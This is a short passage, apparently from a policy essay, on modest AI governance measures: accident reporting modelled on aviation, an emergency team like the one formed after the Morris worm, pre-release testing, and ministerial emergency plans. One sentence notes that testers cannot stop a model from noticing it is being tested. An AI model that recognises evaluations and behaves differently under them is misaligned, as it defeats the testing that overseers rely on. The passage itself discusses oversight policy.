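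The modest measures are different, because people already know how to do them. Aviation authorities have collected accident reports for decades, and the emergency team founded after the Morris worm is a computing equivalent. Tests before release belong only partly in this group, because the institutes know how to test for dangerous abilities but not how to stop a model from noticing the test. Some officials could write an emergency plan in a few months if they had the telephone numbers of the people who run the data centres. In most countries a minister could order such a plan immediately without parliament's approval.
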